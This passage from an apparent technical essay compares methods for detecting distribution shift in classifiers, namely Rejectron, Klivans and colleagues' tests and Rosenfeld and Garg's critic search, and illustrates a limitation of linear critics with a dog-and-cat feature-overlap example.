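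Rejectron relaxes the requirement by ignoring disagreements that affect few test inputs. It would detect an island full of soft green papayas, but might miss a single one in a large shipment. This is a serious limitation if one mistake can do a lot of harm. The tests of Klivans and colleagues can stop a deployment after a shift, but they do not identify which inputs a person should label.

For networks in use, Rosenfeld and Garg's search for a critic comes closest, because it looks for an alternative rule that fits the familiar data but changes the predictions on the new data. Restricting the critic to linear functions of the network's features prevents every input from being treated as ambiguous, but the search can then find only the ambiguities that those features preserve. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so a linear critic that agrees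 with the network on cats would also classify most of the dogs as cats, and the search would find little disagreement.
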